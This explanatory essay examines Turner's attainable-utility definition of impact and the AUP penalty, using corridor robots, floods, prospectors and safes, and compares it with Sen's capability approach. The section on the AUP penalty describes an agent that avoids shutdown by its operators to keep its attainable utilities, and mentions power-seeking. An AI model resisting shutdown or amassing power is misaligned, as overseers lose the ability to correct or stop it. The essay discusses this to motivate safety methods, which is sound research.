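# Why impact defined as change in attainable utility depends on the agent

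## Defining impact by what an agent can achieve

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, an impact measure is a rule for scoring how much an action or event matters. In 2018, Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed one that scores an event by how much it changes an agent's ability to achieve its goals. That ability, expressed as a number, is called attainable utility (AU). An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a deer, or a program that steers a robot. Agents differ in their abilities and circumstances, so the same flood or theft can have a large impact on one and none on another. This matters for AI safety because the main method that uses this definition aims to protect people by measuring impact on a machine.

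### Why researchers wanted a measure

Researchers became interested in impact because it is hard to specify a goal that covers everything a designer cares about. Designers often give an AI agent its goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns points to situations or actions, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns many points. Anything the rule leaves out has no effect on the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a robot that kicks a credit card under the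 fridge while crossing a room, because no one thought to penalise that.

These harms are usually called negative side effects. Amodei and colleagues thought it worth looking for general ways to prevent them, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. They also expected side effects to be negative on average, because the present arrangement of a room or a city partly reflects what people want, and changing it without regard to those wants is more likely to make it worse than better.

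*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) extended this worry to far more powerful systems. Such a system could follow an instruction to filter spam by shutting down the internet, or an instruction to cure someone's cancer by killing the patient along with the cells. The more powerful the system, the more safety clauses its instructions would need. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed instead to require that the system change little, so that it would filter a few more messages and otherwise leave the world alone. Researchers still test current systems for side effects. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, measures whether agents that run on large language models will spend fuel to avoid killing animals, a harm that their task objectives never mention.

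In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat writing a reward function as a repeated game, in which the designers supply a reward function, watch the agent act on it, correct it, and repeat. They use this game to explain why some mistakes are worse than others. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place does little harm because the next correction fixes the fault, but if it breaks expensive equipment, no correction to its reward function will undo the damage. The equipment could have made many kinds of widget, so losing it sets back many possible goals at once, very likely including the one the designers meant to specify.

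The obvious way to measure impact is to compare the state of the world after the AI acts with its state at the start, or with a world in which the AI never ran. A designer can then penalise the AI for the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing millions or even billions of variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Turner instead looked at how a change affects someone's prospects.

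### Attainable utility in a small world

Turner started with the observation that people tend to call an event bad when it leaves them less able to achieve their goals. Extending this idea from bad events to all events gives a general definition of impact as "change to our ability to achieve goals". Making one paperclip has little impact because it leaves almost every other project as feasible as before. Turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact because it uses up the energy that the other projects would need.

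Ability, in this sense, includes what an agent could obtain as well as what it currently holds. Turner contrasts the dollars a person has with the additional dollars that the person could get within a year by acting as well as possible. The attainable amount depends on health, skill, tools and the job market. A fire that destroys a carpenter's workshop may leave their bank balance unchanged that day but eliminate most of the income they could have earned over the next year.

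The mathematics uses a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a world in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function *T* that gives the probability with which an action in one state leads to each other state. It also has a reward function *R* and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (Turner has since warned that in trained AI systems reward shapes behaviour without necessarily becoming the system's goal. In what follows a reward function is only a way of writing a goal down.) The optimal value of a state, *V\**, is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state if it follows the best possible plan:

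$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The Q-value of an action *a* in state *s* is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, each weighted by its probability. The best action is the one with the highest Q-value. The podcast AXRP (2021), in an interview with Turner, explains an action's Q-value as a measure of how well one can achieve a goal after taking that action in that state.

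Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), equates AU in reinforcement learning with this optimal value in the post *The Gears of Impact*. Turner acknowledges that the impact people feel seems to follow a forecast of what they will actually do, which may not be the best they could do. The small example here assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, so the two are the same.

For example, a robot might be in a corridor of four rooms, A, B, C and D, with a door between C and D. Each turn, it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring room. If its goal is to be in room D, it earns one point for every turn it spends there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the best plan from D is to stay put, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, adding up to 10. From C the robot needs one turn to reach D, so the optimal value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. From B it is 8.1, and from A it is 7.29. If the robot's goal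 is room A instead, the optimal values are 10 from A, 9 from B, 8.1 from C and 7.29 from D.

Impact is then a subtraction:

$$I(\text{event};\ \text{agent},\ \text{goal})=\text{AU after the event}-\text{AU before the event}$$

Now let the door between C and D lock for good. The impact depends on which robot stands in the corridor, and where.

| Robot | Goal | AU before | AU after | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
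| In room C | Room D | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| In room C | Room A | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| In room D | Room A | 7.29 | 0 | −7.29 |
| In room D | Room D | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| In room C, with a key that takes one turn to use | Room D | 9 | 8.1 | −0.9 |

The physical change is the same in every row, so a measure based only on the bolt's position would give all five the same value.

The baseline for impact is what the agent already had reason to expect. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, imagines people who grew up expecting the sun to explode. Learning that it will not explode would be a very big deal for them, but it has no impact on everyone else, who already planned on the sun surviving.

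A change of plan does not always count as impact either. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, another post by Turner, a reader objected that a passenger's address greatly affects what a taxi driver does next, even if the driver likes all addresses equally. Turner answered that such a driver has learned something but is no better or worse placed to get what they want, so there is no impact in the intended sense. The reply is consistent, but it makes the term narrower than the everyday word, which also covers upheavals that leave a person neither better nor worse off.

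### From the definition to a penalty

Turner wanted the definition in order to restrain AI agents. The method that came out of it, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an AI agent for changing its own attainable utilities compared with doing nothing. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue and which serve only to measure how its abilities change. In the version that Turner and colleagues published in 2019, the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

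$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing and *Qᵢ* gives the Q-values for auxiliary goal *i*. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)}\cdot\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

The designer sets λ, and a higher value makes the agent more cautious. Dividing by Scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units used to score the auxiliary goals.

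Suppose the robot is in room C of the corridor, with "be in A" and "be in D" as its auxiliary goals and an extra action that permanently locks the door to D. If it waits a turn, its Q-values are 7.29 for A and 8.1 for D. If it steps left into B, they become 8.1 and 7.29, so each changes by 0.81 and the unscaled penalty is 1.62. If it locks the door, the value for A stays at 7.29 and the value for D drops to zero, so the penalty is 8.1. This is five times the penalty for stepping left, even though nobody told the robot that doors matter.

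AUP does not require the designer to know the correct goal or include it among the auxiliary ones. It relies instead on the tendency of seemingly unrelated abilities to rise and fall together. For example, an hour of hiking takes a person further from the airport, and breaking a machine interferes with every product it could make. If this tendency holds widely, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a handful of arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Turner had proved a limited result in this direction in 2018. If the set of goals includes every computable one, an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other. The theorem does not establish how large the other change will be or whether anyone would care about it.

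Unlike the bare definition, the penalty ignores the sign of a change, so an agent is penalized for becoming more able as well as less able. Turner and colleagues defend this with the example of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. Once off, it can achieve nothing, so avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utilities relative to doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, describes it as an added benefit that an agent which preserves attainability has a reason not to amass power or improve itself.

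A larger departure is that the 2018 definition refers to "our" ability to achieve goals, while the penalty measures the machine's. Turner used the machine's ability as a proxy, arguing that human ability is complicated to formalise and that the proxy led to better behaviour. The substitution would be harmless if events had the same impact on every agent.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) lists attainable utility among the representative impact measures and argues that all of them work only in fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require the state of the world to be observable. Turner extended AUP to richer environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules, but these are still far less open-ended than a setting like the internet.

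### Where the differences between agents come from

Turner set out the wider theory in *Reframing Impact* (2019), a sequence of illustrated posts. One picture shows a forest submerged by the ocean, where the attainable utility (AU) of survival has fallen for deer and risen for fish. Turner attributes such asymmetries to an agent's capabilities, goals, vantage point and knowledge.

The deer and the fish share the goal of survival, but only the fish can breathe in water, so the example mostly concerns capability. An agent's capability consists of its available actions, its speed and its skill at finding plans. The robot with a key differs from the keyless robot in room C only in capability, and it loses 0.9 when the door is locked, while the keyless robot loses 9.

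An event can affect two agents differently even if they differ only in their goals. Two equally capable people watch the flood from the same hill, each with the same kind of boat. One had planned to cut timber in the forest, and the other likes to fish. The flood ruins the first person's plans but makes it easier for the second to fish.

An agent's vantage point is where and when it is, which determines the futures open to it. A deer on a ridge ten miles inland loses little to the flood, and so does one that crossed the forest last month and was not going back. Turner makes the same point with a traffic jam, which feels like a disaster to commuters who are already late but hardly matters to drivers elsewhere. In the corridor, a robot whose goal is room A loses all its attainable utility if the door locks while it is in D, but none if it is in C.

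How knowledge affects AU is harder to say. If two equally strong deer are at the same spot and only one knows a path to high ground, that deer has better prospects. But Turner also holds that an agent calculates AU from its own beliefs, which may not match what could really happen. On that reading, a deer that sleeps through the first minutes of the flood has had no change in AU yet, however poor its actual chances have become. The table of robots has no row for knowledge because optimal value is the score of the best plan, whether or not the agent can know of it.

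Capability is the main concern from here on, because it is what changes as AI systems improve and where a machine and the people around it may come to differ most. A comparison meant to isolate capability has to hold the other three fixed. For example, if a powerful agent escapes a flood because it lives uphill, its escape doesn't show how power affects impact.

### Value impact and objective impact

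Turner distinguishes value impact, which affects only agents with particular goals, from objective impact, which affects agents in a given situation whatever their goals. *Value Impact*, one of the first posts in the sequence, illustrates the first with a species of robots that care only about collections of pebbles. When all the pebbles on their planet turn into obsidian blocks, which the robots consider worthless, it is a catastrophe for them but only a geological curiosity to a human observer. An asteroid hitting the Earth, by contrast, has objective impact on a human and a pebble-hoarder standing there, because both die and lose almost everything they could have achieved.

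"Objective" is a misleading word for this kind of impact because it suggests a fact that holds for everyone everywhere. A commenter on *Value Impact* proposed that the word refers to how general an impact is across agents, not to the objective state of the world, and Turner agreed. Someone who finds a hundred dollars benefits objectively in this sense, because more money helps with nearly any goal, but a stranger across town gains nothing. Another commenter pointed out that the cash would be useless on the robots' planet if the local economy ran on pebbles. Turner accepted this too, since a resource's value depends on the futures it makes possible, and those depend on context.

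The boundary between the two kinds is also not sharp. A gift voucher that works in a single chain of video game shops is useful for more goals than an obsidian-free pebble, but for far fewer than cash. Asked where to draw the line, Turner declined to draw one, expecting natural events to nearly always affect either a very large or a very small share of possible agents. The voucher suggests that intermediate cases are fairly common in ordinary life, though they may be rarer among the catastrophes the theory mainly addresses. Turner also sets aside agents that rate every outcome equally, since no event can have any impact on them.

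The distinction between value impact and objective impact is based on how an event's effect on an agent varies with the agent's goal while its situation stays fixed. It doesn't address how the effect varies with the agent's capability. An asteroid strike is an objective impact on everyone who can't prevent it, whatever their goals, but an agent able to deflect the asteroid might lose no more than the cost of the rocket.

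## Why one event affects weak and strong agents differently

Suppose that several agents share a goal, a location and the same knowledge, and differ only in capability. Each agent's AU is its chance of achieving the goal if it follows its best plan, from 0 to 1. Because the agents share a goal, a drop from 1 to 0.5 means the same thing for each of them, whereas agents with different goals may not share a scale. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a similar scale to measure human power. A person scores 1 for a goal already attained, 0 for a goal they have no chance of attaining, and otherwise the probability of attaining it, reduced for each step of delay. The paper calculates that probability from a model of how people behave, which may fall short of the best plan.

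### Substitution

Three neighbours live on a river bank, and each wants to reach the market on the far side by evening. The first has a broken leg, cannot leave home and has nobody to help. The second can walk to the market over the bridge. The third can walk there too, and owns a boat that makes the crossing nine times in ten. When a flood washes away the bridge, the injured neighbour's chance of reaching the market stays at 0, the walker's falls from 1 to 0, and the boat owner's falls from 1 to 0.9.

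The boat owner loses little because the boat is a good substitute for the bridge. If an event does nothing except rule out some of an agent's plans, the loss is a simple difference:

$$\text{loss}=\text{value of the best plan before}-\text{value of the best plan that remains}$$

The impact is 1 − 0 = 1 for the walker and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the boat owner. It depends on how good the best backup plan is, not on how many there are. Someone with a dozen leaky rafts, each with a one-in-ten chance of getting across, would fall to an attainable utility of 0.1 if there were time for only one attempt.

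Strong agents tend to have better substitutes than weak ones, but a substitute helps only if it survives the event. When a flood blocks a road, someone with a boat can still travel, but if the flood also sinks the boat, its owner loses as much as someone who could only walk.

The agent also needs spare capacity to make up for a loss. Suppose two merchants each want to move as much grain across the river as possible. Both send ten tonnes a day over the bridge, and one also ships eight tonnes by boat, which is all the boat can carry. If they lose the bridge, both ship ten tonnes less a day, because the boat was already full and can't take any of the bridge's grain. Substitution therefore protects an agent that needs only one of its routes far better than an agent that wants to use them all as much as possible.

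### Access

A strong agent can also lose things that a weak agent could never have used. In *Reframing Impact*, Turner describes a settler choosing where to live who finds hills rich in ore that the settler's tools cannot reach. The ore is useless until the settler gets better tools.

In a variation on this example, three prospectors camp at the same hill, and each needs enough metal to cast a bell. The first has only hand tools and can gather scraps near the surface, which gives a 0.3 chance of success. The second also has a drill that reaches a deep vein, which raises the chance to 0.8. The third has hand tools, a drill and a machine that can synthesise the metal, so success is certain. Then an earthquake destroys the deep vein.

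| Event | Agent | AU before | AU after | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood takes the bridge | Cannot leave home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Can walk | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| | Can walk and has a boat | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Earthquake destroys the vein | Hand tools | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| | Hand tools and drill | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| | Hand tools, drill and synthesis | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, the moderately capable agent loses the most. Either event harms an agent only if the agent could have used what disappears and cannot fully replace it. The weakest agent could not use it, and the strongest can replace all or most of it.

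This pattern is common but not universal. When a village's public tap runs dry, the poorest households may suffer most, because they relied on it while richer households have wells. But if a fire destroys the only telescope of its kind, the loss falls on the few astronomers skilled enough to use it. Which agents suffer most depends on how much capability it takes to use the resource and to replace it.

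Access also depends on what an agent will be able to do later. Suppose a settler has no other source of metal but will own a drill in five years. If each year of delay reduces the score by a tenth, the deep vein is worth 0.8 × 0.9⁵ to the settler today, or about 0.47. An earthquake that destroys the vein removes all of that value, even though the settler cannot reach the ore yet. An agent loses nothing only if it has no prospect of using the resource within the period that matters to it.

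A lack of access can be an injustice in its own right. *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) describes a citizen who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. If the government closes that station, her ability to vote doesn't change, while a neighbour with a car may lose it. An official who looked only at changes in attainable utility would find that the closure did her no harm and might never learn that she already couldn't vote.

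In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, a reader raised a related point about a maze in which a traveller can no longer reach the goal. The reader argued that a traveller who had no reason to think the goal was reachable has no ability to lose. Turner called the criticism fair and explained that the rules of the maze, which the post had left out, did make the goal reachable at first. Neither the reader's traveller nor the injured neighbour registers a loss. Learning about the route would change that for the traveller, who lacks only the expectation of reaching the goal, but not for the neighbour, who lacks the means.

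### Saturation

On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent can lose at most its current AU and gain at most 1 minus its current AU. This limits the losses of weak agents, whose AU is near 0, and the gains of strong agents, whose AU is near 1. If the town had built a second bridge beside the first before the flood, neither the walker nor the boat owner would have gained anything, because both were already certain to reach the market.

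This effect is distinct from substitution. The prospector who can synthesise metal has an AU of 1 and so has further to fall than anyone else, but stays at 1 without the vein because of the synthesis machine. If the machine broke after the vein had gone, its owner would fall from 1 to 0.3 and lose more than the drill owner lost in the earthquake.

Saturation also makes an event's impact depend on what has already gone wrong. Suppose the market burns down an hour after the flood. The fire doesn't reduce the walker's attainable utility, since the walker had already lost any chance of getting there, but it reduces the boat owner's by 0.9. If the fire had come first, it would have reduced attainable utility by 1 for each of them, and the flood would have had no further effect. The total loss is the same in either order, but the fire's share depends on which came first, so a person who has suffered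 one disaster may seem unaffected by the next.

Optimal value can have lower and upper limits even when it isn't a probability. In an MDP where the agent earns between zero and one point per turn, optimal value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The merchants who want to move as much grain as possible have no practical upper limit, so more bridges would keep helping them long after the walker had stopped benefiting.

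### What greater capability guarantees

These examples leave open whether some general rule connects capability to impact. One rule does hold for AU itself. Let agents A and B have the same goal and face the same MDP, except that in every state B has all of A's actions, with the same results, and possibly others as well. Then B's optimal value is at least as high as A's in every state:

$$V^*_B(s)\ \ge\ V^*_A(s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

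B can carry out every step of A's best plan, and each step leads to the same states with the same probabilities and earns the same rewards. The plan is therefore worth the same to B as to A. B's best plan is at least as good as A's, because B could always choose A's.

The argument assumes that B finds its best plan, since extra options could lead a poorer planner to choose a worse one. It also assumes that the rest of the world does not react to what B can do. A bank clerk known to have the combination to the safe has an option that other clerks lack, but is also more likely to be threatened by a robber. When others react like this, B's extra ability changes the transition probabilities, and B may be worse off.

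Turner proves a related result, that states with "more options" have more POWER, a formal measure of power that is roughly an agent's optimal value averaged over many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) illustrates this with a fork at which the right-hand path offers strictly more choices. For any goal that makes the left path strictly better, swapping the rewards of certain states gives a goal that makes the right path strictly better. The right path is therefore optimal for most goals. It isn't optimal for all of them, because an agent that goes right may give up something it wanted on the left. B gives up nothing by having extra actions, so the inequality between A and B holds for every goal.

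All of these results compare levels of ability. Impact is a change in level, and for changes there is no such guarantee. Write V for each agent's optimal value before an event and V′ for its value afterwards, so that the impact on each agent is V′ − V. Subtracting the impact on A from the impact on B gives

$$(V'_B-V_B)-(V'_A-V_A)=(V'_B-V'_A)-(V_B-V_A)$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the two agents after the event minus the gap before it. Neither gap can be negative as long as B keeps its advantage in actions, but the event can narrow or widen the gap. If an event harms both agents, the stronger one loses more if and only if the gap narrows. The earthquake closes a gap of 0.5 between the drill owner and the prospector with hand tools, so the drill owner loses more. The flood opens a gap of 0.9 between the boat owner and the walker, so the walker loses more.

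The inequality is the only limit on the possible impacts. Suppose we choose any two values between 0 and 1 for A, one before the event and one after, and any two in the same range for B that are at least as high as A's at the same time. The agents face a task that takes a single step. A has one method, whose chances of success before and after the event equal A's chosen values. B has that method and a second one, whose chances equal B's chosen values. B's second method is always at least as good as the first, so both agents have exactly the values we chose. We therefore can't infer from B being more capable than A which of them an event will affect more, or in which direction.

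### When one agent gains and another loses

If each agent finds the best plan available, an event that only removes plans can't help anyone, and an event that only adds plans can't harm anyone. So an event can help one agent and harm another with the same goal only if it removes some plans and adds or improves others.

Floods often close some options and open others. Suppose two people want to travel to a town downstream. The road is muddy, and the river is too shallow for boats. Both can walk, with a 0.8 chance of arriving in time. One of them also owns a boat. Heavy rain then covers the road and makes the river deep enough to sail on. The walker's chance of arriving in time falls to 0, while the boat owner's rises to 0.95 because sailing is now more reliable than walking was. The deer and fish in Turner's flooded forest also fare differently, but neither can do everything the other can.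 Here, the boat owner can do everything the walker can, and the flood still affects them in opposite directions.

The same event can raise a weaker agent's attainable utility and lower a stronger agent's. For example, a railway station replaces the stairs to a platform with a ramp, which takes a little longer to climb. For a passenger in a wheelchair who wants to catch a train and could not reach the platform before, attainable utility rises from 0 to 0.9. For a passenger who could always catch the train by running up the stairs, it falls from 1 to 0.9. The walking passenger can still do everything the other can, but no longer has an advantage in catching the train.

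Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, also observe that a positive effect for one agent may be a negative effect for another. They propose giving an AI agent extra reward according to how well others will be able to do in the state it leaves behind. In place of the AI agent's own abilities, they use a set of value functions that may represent different people, each with a probability. Their different ways of combining these lead to different decisions about the ramp. Suppose a building robot gives the two passengers equal weight:

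| Rule for scoring the result | Keep the stairs | Build the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the passengers' values | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value for the worst-off passenger | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average, with no credit for gains over the starting state | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The average and worst-case rules both favour the ramp. The last rule favours the stairs because it counts the walking passenger's small loss but not the other passenger's large gain. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed it to discourage negative change without rewarding improvement. A robot that follows this rule may avoid harming people, but it will also tend to preserve arrangements that already exclude some of them. It therefore matters who gains and who loses, even when the total change is small.

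### Why the weakest and strongest may register nothing

The injured neighbour can't achieve the goal whatever happens to the bridge, and the prospector with the synthesis machine can achieve it whatever happens to the vein, so the impact on both is zero. In the extreme case, an agent that can do nothing and an agent that can undo anything may look equally unaffected by a catastrophe.

An agent with no useful actions can still have much to lose, because AU includes what the agent will receive without doing anything. If a friend had been bringing the injured neighbour goods from the market over the bridge, and the neighbour's goal was to have them by evening, the flood would have greatly reduced the neighbour's AU. An asteroid takes nearly everything from people who can do nothing about it. A powerless agent loses nothing only if no one, itself included, was going to bring about its goal. People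 who can do little for themselves often depend heavily on others, so they may be among those an event affects most.

At the other extreme, an agent that can reverse an event loses only the time and resources that the reversal takes. Suppose the agent can reliably get back to its earlier situation in *k* turns, and the attempt earns no negative rewards. Its loss is then at most

$$(1-\gamma^k)\,V^*(s)$$

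where *s* is the earlier situation. The robot with a key in the corridor shows how this works. Its AU was 9, the key took one turn to use, and γ was 0.9, so the limit is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which is exactly what it lost. Speed matters for the same reason. A robot that needed five turns to pick the lock could lose up to 3.7, and one that could open the door instantly would lose nothing.

An agent that can reverse an event is protected from losses, but it can still gain from the event, because it can leave a result it likes in place. For the event to have no impact on it at all, the agent must also have been able to bring about the same change itself without giving anything up, as the omnipotent agent that Turner imagined in 2018 could. The agent must also survive the event with its abilities intact. For example, the ability to rebuild any bridge in an afternoon does not protect an engineer who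 drowns in a flood.

An impact of zero therefore means little unless one also knows the agent's attainable utility (AU). It may reflect deprivation if the AU is 0, or security if the AU is 1. If the AU is in between, as with the prospector who has only hand tools, the event may be irrelevant to what the agent can achieve.

### The comparison with wealth

A sceptic might say that this restates the familiar idea that losses matter less to the rich. Economists explain that idea by diminishing marginal utility, which means that each additional unit of money or goods adds less to a person's utility than the one before. *Freer than Others*, in the London Review of Books, gives the standard example that an extra £100 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

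The comparison works well for the walker and the boat owner, because the boat owner has more ways to get across and so loses less when one disappears. It also works when a person has many wants and spends money on the most urgent first. A poor person who loses a hundred pounds may give up dinner, while a rich person gives up something trivial.

If everyone gets utility from money in the same way, and each additional pound adds less, then a given loss should always hurt the poorest person most. This pattern, familiar from economics, fails for the weakest agents when impact is measured by whether they can still reach a particular goal. Suppose three people have £20, £55 and £200, and each wants a train ticket that costs £50. If a thief takes £10 from each, only the person with £55 loses the ability to travel, because the poorest already couldn't afford the ticket and the richest still can.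 The difference arises because the goal has a threshold, not because of any doubt about whether the weakest agent really lost something, since all three lost the same amount of money. Averaging over many goals with different prices might restore the economists' pattern, but there is no reason to expect it for a single goal.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, showed that diminishing marginal utility doesn't determine who gains most from a resource, even when it holds for each person. He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any level of income as another person, whom he called a pleasure-wizard. A policy that maximises total utility would give the pleasure-wizard more income. For example, if utility rises with the square root of income and there are 100 units to share, total utility is highest when the disabled person gets 20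 and the pleasure-wizard gets 80. The disabled person then has less income and also benefits less from each unit of it.

Sen argued that people with low total utility do not necessarily gain more from an extra unit, though he did not claim that they always gain less. Similarly, if A or B has a low AU, an event will not necessarily change it by a lot.

Sen's own proposal is closer to attainable utility. He argued that a theory of equality should consider what people are able to do, such as move about, meet their nutritional needs or take part in the life of the community. Possessions are a poor guide to this because people differ substantially in how well they convert goods into abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bicycle, which provides much mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child and very little to someone who never learned. If a thief takes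 the bicycle, the first person loses that mobility and the second loses almost none. This is another form of the access mechanism. The two thefts would score the same on a measure that counted only stolen bicycles.

The match is not exact, partly because "capability" has different meanings. In Sen's work, it refers to the real opportunity to do something, which depends on roads, laws and social customs as well as on a person's body and skills. A woman who rides well may still get little mobility from a bicycle if her society doesn't allow women to cycle. The narrower sense of capability, which distinguishes the walker from the boat owner, covers only what the agent brings to the situation, not the roads or customs. Sen's capability is therefore closer to AU than to this narrower sense.

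The other difference concerns what people want. Sen described a disabled person who is content because of a jolly disposition or low aspirations, and argued that this person still has needs that utility doesn't capture. AU for a person's actual goal has a similar weakness. If someone has given up on leaving the house and wants only to watch the garden, a broken lift doesn't reduce their chance of getting what they want. Sen would still count their lost ability to move about.

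Measuring AU for many possible goals, including ones the person has abandoned, partly answers this objection. Heitzig and Potham, who cite Sen as an inspiration, score a person's ability to attain each of a wide range of possible goals, combine the scores and take a logarithm. Someone who can choose with certainty among *k* different goals has log₂ *k* bits of power. Going from two attainable goals to one is a loss of one bit, while going from 1,000 to 999 is a loss of about 0.0014 bits. The sceptic's comparison holds here, because the logarithm makes the loss of one option matter less to a person who has many. But a person with only one attainable goal is already at zero, the lowest possible score, so the measure can't show any further loss.

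## Best possible plan or best plan the agent can find

Most of the agents described so far find the best plan open to them, but real agents often miss it. A chess position may contain a winning sequence that neither player sees, and the word "attainable" leaves open whether that win counts. An agent's attainable utility (AU) could mean its optimal value, which is the score of the best plan that exists. It could also mean the score of the plan the agent would actually find with its limited time, knowledge and skill, which we can call its bounded ability. The choice matters because an event can greatly change one without affecting the other.

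### The soldiers and the safe

In a June 2020 talk, Turner described a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. He suggested that some strange sequence of movements would probably incapacitate every soldier who saw it, because human brains are not secure systems. If so, the best plan for almost any goal begins with those movements and then continues as though the soldiers had never come. The person's optimal value is therefore still high for most goals. Their POWER, which averages optimal value over many goals, is also high, even though most people would call them helpless.

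Nobody knows whether such movements exist. In the discussion of the talk, one person cited epilepsy as evidence that a sight can disable a brain, and another found the idea plausible but hesitated to call it probable. A locked safe is a less speculative example. Suppose the safe has one of a million possible six-digit codes, and an agent who wants the document inside has an hour, enough for 60 attempts. The best possible plan is to type the correct code first time, and it scores 1 even if nobody knows the code. The agent can only guess, so the best plan it can find has a 60 in a million chance of success, or 0.00006.

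| Situation | Optimal value | Bounded ability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe locked, code unknown | 1 | 0.00006 |
| Time for 600 attempts instead of 60 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Someone writes the code on the wall | 1 | 1 |
| Someone welds the safe shut | 0 | 0 |

Writing the code on the wall leaves the agent's optimal value unchanged but raises its bounded ability by almost 1. Welding the safe shut lowers the optimal value from 1 to 0 but the bounded ability only from 0.00006 to 0. So a measure based on optimal value can miss events that open up an opportunity by revealing it, and can count the destruction of opportunities that nobody was going to find.

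A defender of optimal value could blame the model instead, but changing the model only solves the problem of missing information. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent's plan can depend on the full state of the world, including the code. Researchers also use models in which part of the state is hidden, so the best plan can use only what the agent has observed. For an agent that has never seen the code, that plan succeeds 60 times in a million, which is the right answer. But suppose the code is the answer to a sum painted on the door, and the sum takes a day to work out by hand. The agent can see everything it needs, so the best plan based on its observations opens the safe at once. If the agent has only an hour and no calculator, though, it is no more able to open the safe than before.

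Philosophers have argued about a similar gap. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) pointed out that she could not beat Anatoly Karpov, the former world chess champion, even though she could make each move in at least one sequence that would beat him. She argued that if "ought" implies "can", objective consequentialism, the view that people always ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences, is false, because people usually cannot produce the best consequences available to them. Erik Carlson replied in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999) that this inability is doubtful, and that even if there is a sense in which people cannot produce the best consequences, objective consequentialism doesn't require them to do so in that sense. Andrić (2016) re-examined the argument and Carlson's objections.

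An impact measure doesn't have to settle what "can" means in ethics. The chess player's optimal value and bounded ability are both legitimate numbers, and which one to use depends on the measure's purpose. If the purpose is to notice when people gain or lose real opportunities, the safe example supports using bounded ability.

### A fixed planner and many goals

Turner's repair for the soldiers case was to build the limits of the agent into the definition. Take a planning algorithm about as capable as a human. Give it everything the person has observed so far, together with a goal, and it returns a plan. Score the plan by how well it would do in the person's situation, repeat this for many goals, and take the average:

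$$\text{Ability}(A,h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i^{A(h,g_i)}(h)$$

Here *A* is the algorithm, *h* is the history of observations, *A*(*h*, *gᵢ*) is the plan the algorithm returns for goal *gᵢ*, and *Vᵢ* is that plan's score for the goal. Replacing each plan with the best one that exists would give the average optimal value for the same goals, which can't be lower.

A human-level algorithm facing the soldiers would not come up with the twitches. Whatever goal it was given, its plan would almost always end in gunfire a few seconds later, so the average would be close to zero. This matches the ordinary judgement that the person has very little power.

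Suppose the agent's room contains a telephone, a newspaper and an unlocked door as well as the safe, and that we test four goals: get the document, phone a friend, read the news and leave. The algorithm scores 0.00006 on the first and 1 on each of the others, for an average of 0.750015. When someone writes the code on the wall, the average rises to 1. The average optimal value is 1 both before and after. The result depends on which goals we include, since the algorithm's average would not change if none of them required the document.

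The repair also helps explain how people can have the power to act differently even if determinism means they will only ever take one course of action. Turner treated a person as running an algorithm and asked how well that algorithm would do if given other goals. Someone who is certain to read the newspaper this afternoon can still have the power to phone a friend, because the same algorithm would have made the call if that had been the goal.

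### The agent's own estimate

A third possible meaning of AU is what the agent believes it can achieve. In this sense, the deer that slept through the start of the flood had not yet lost any AU. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner wrote that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want.

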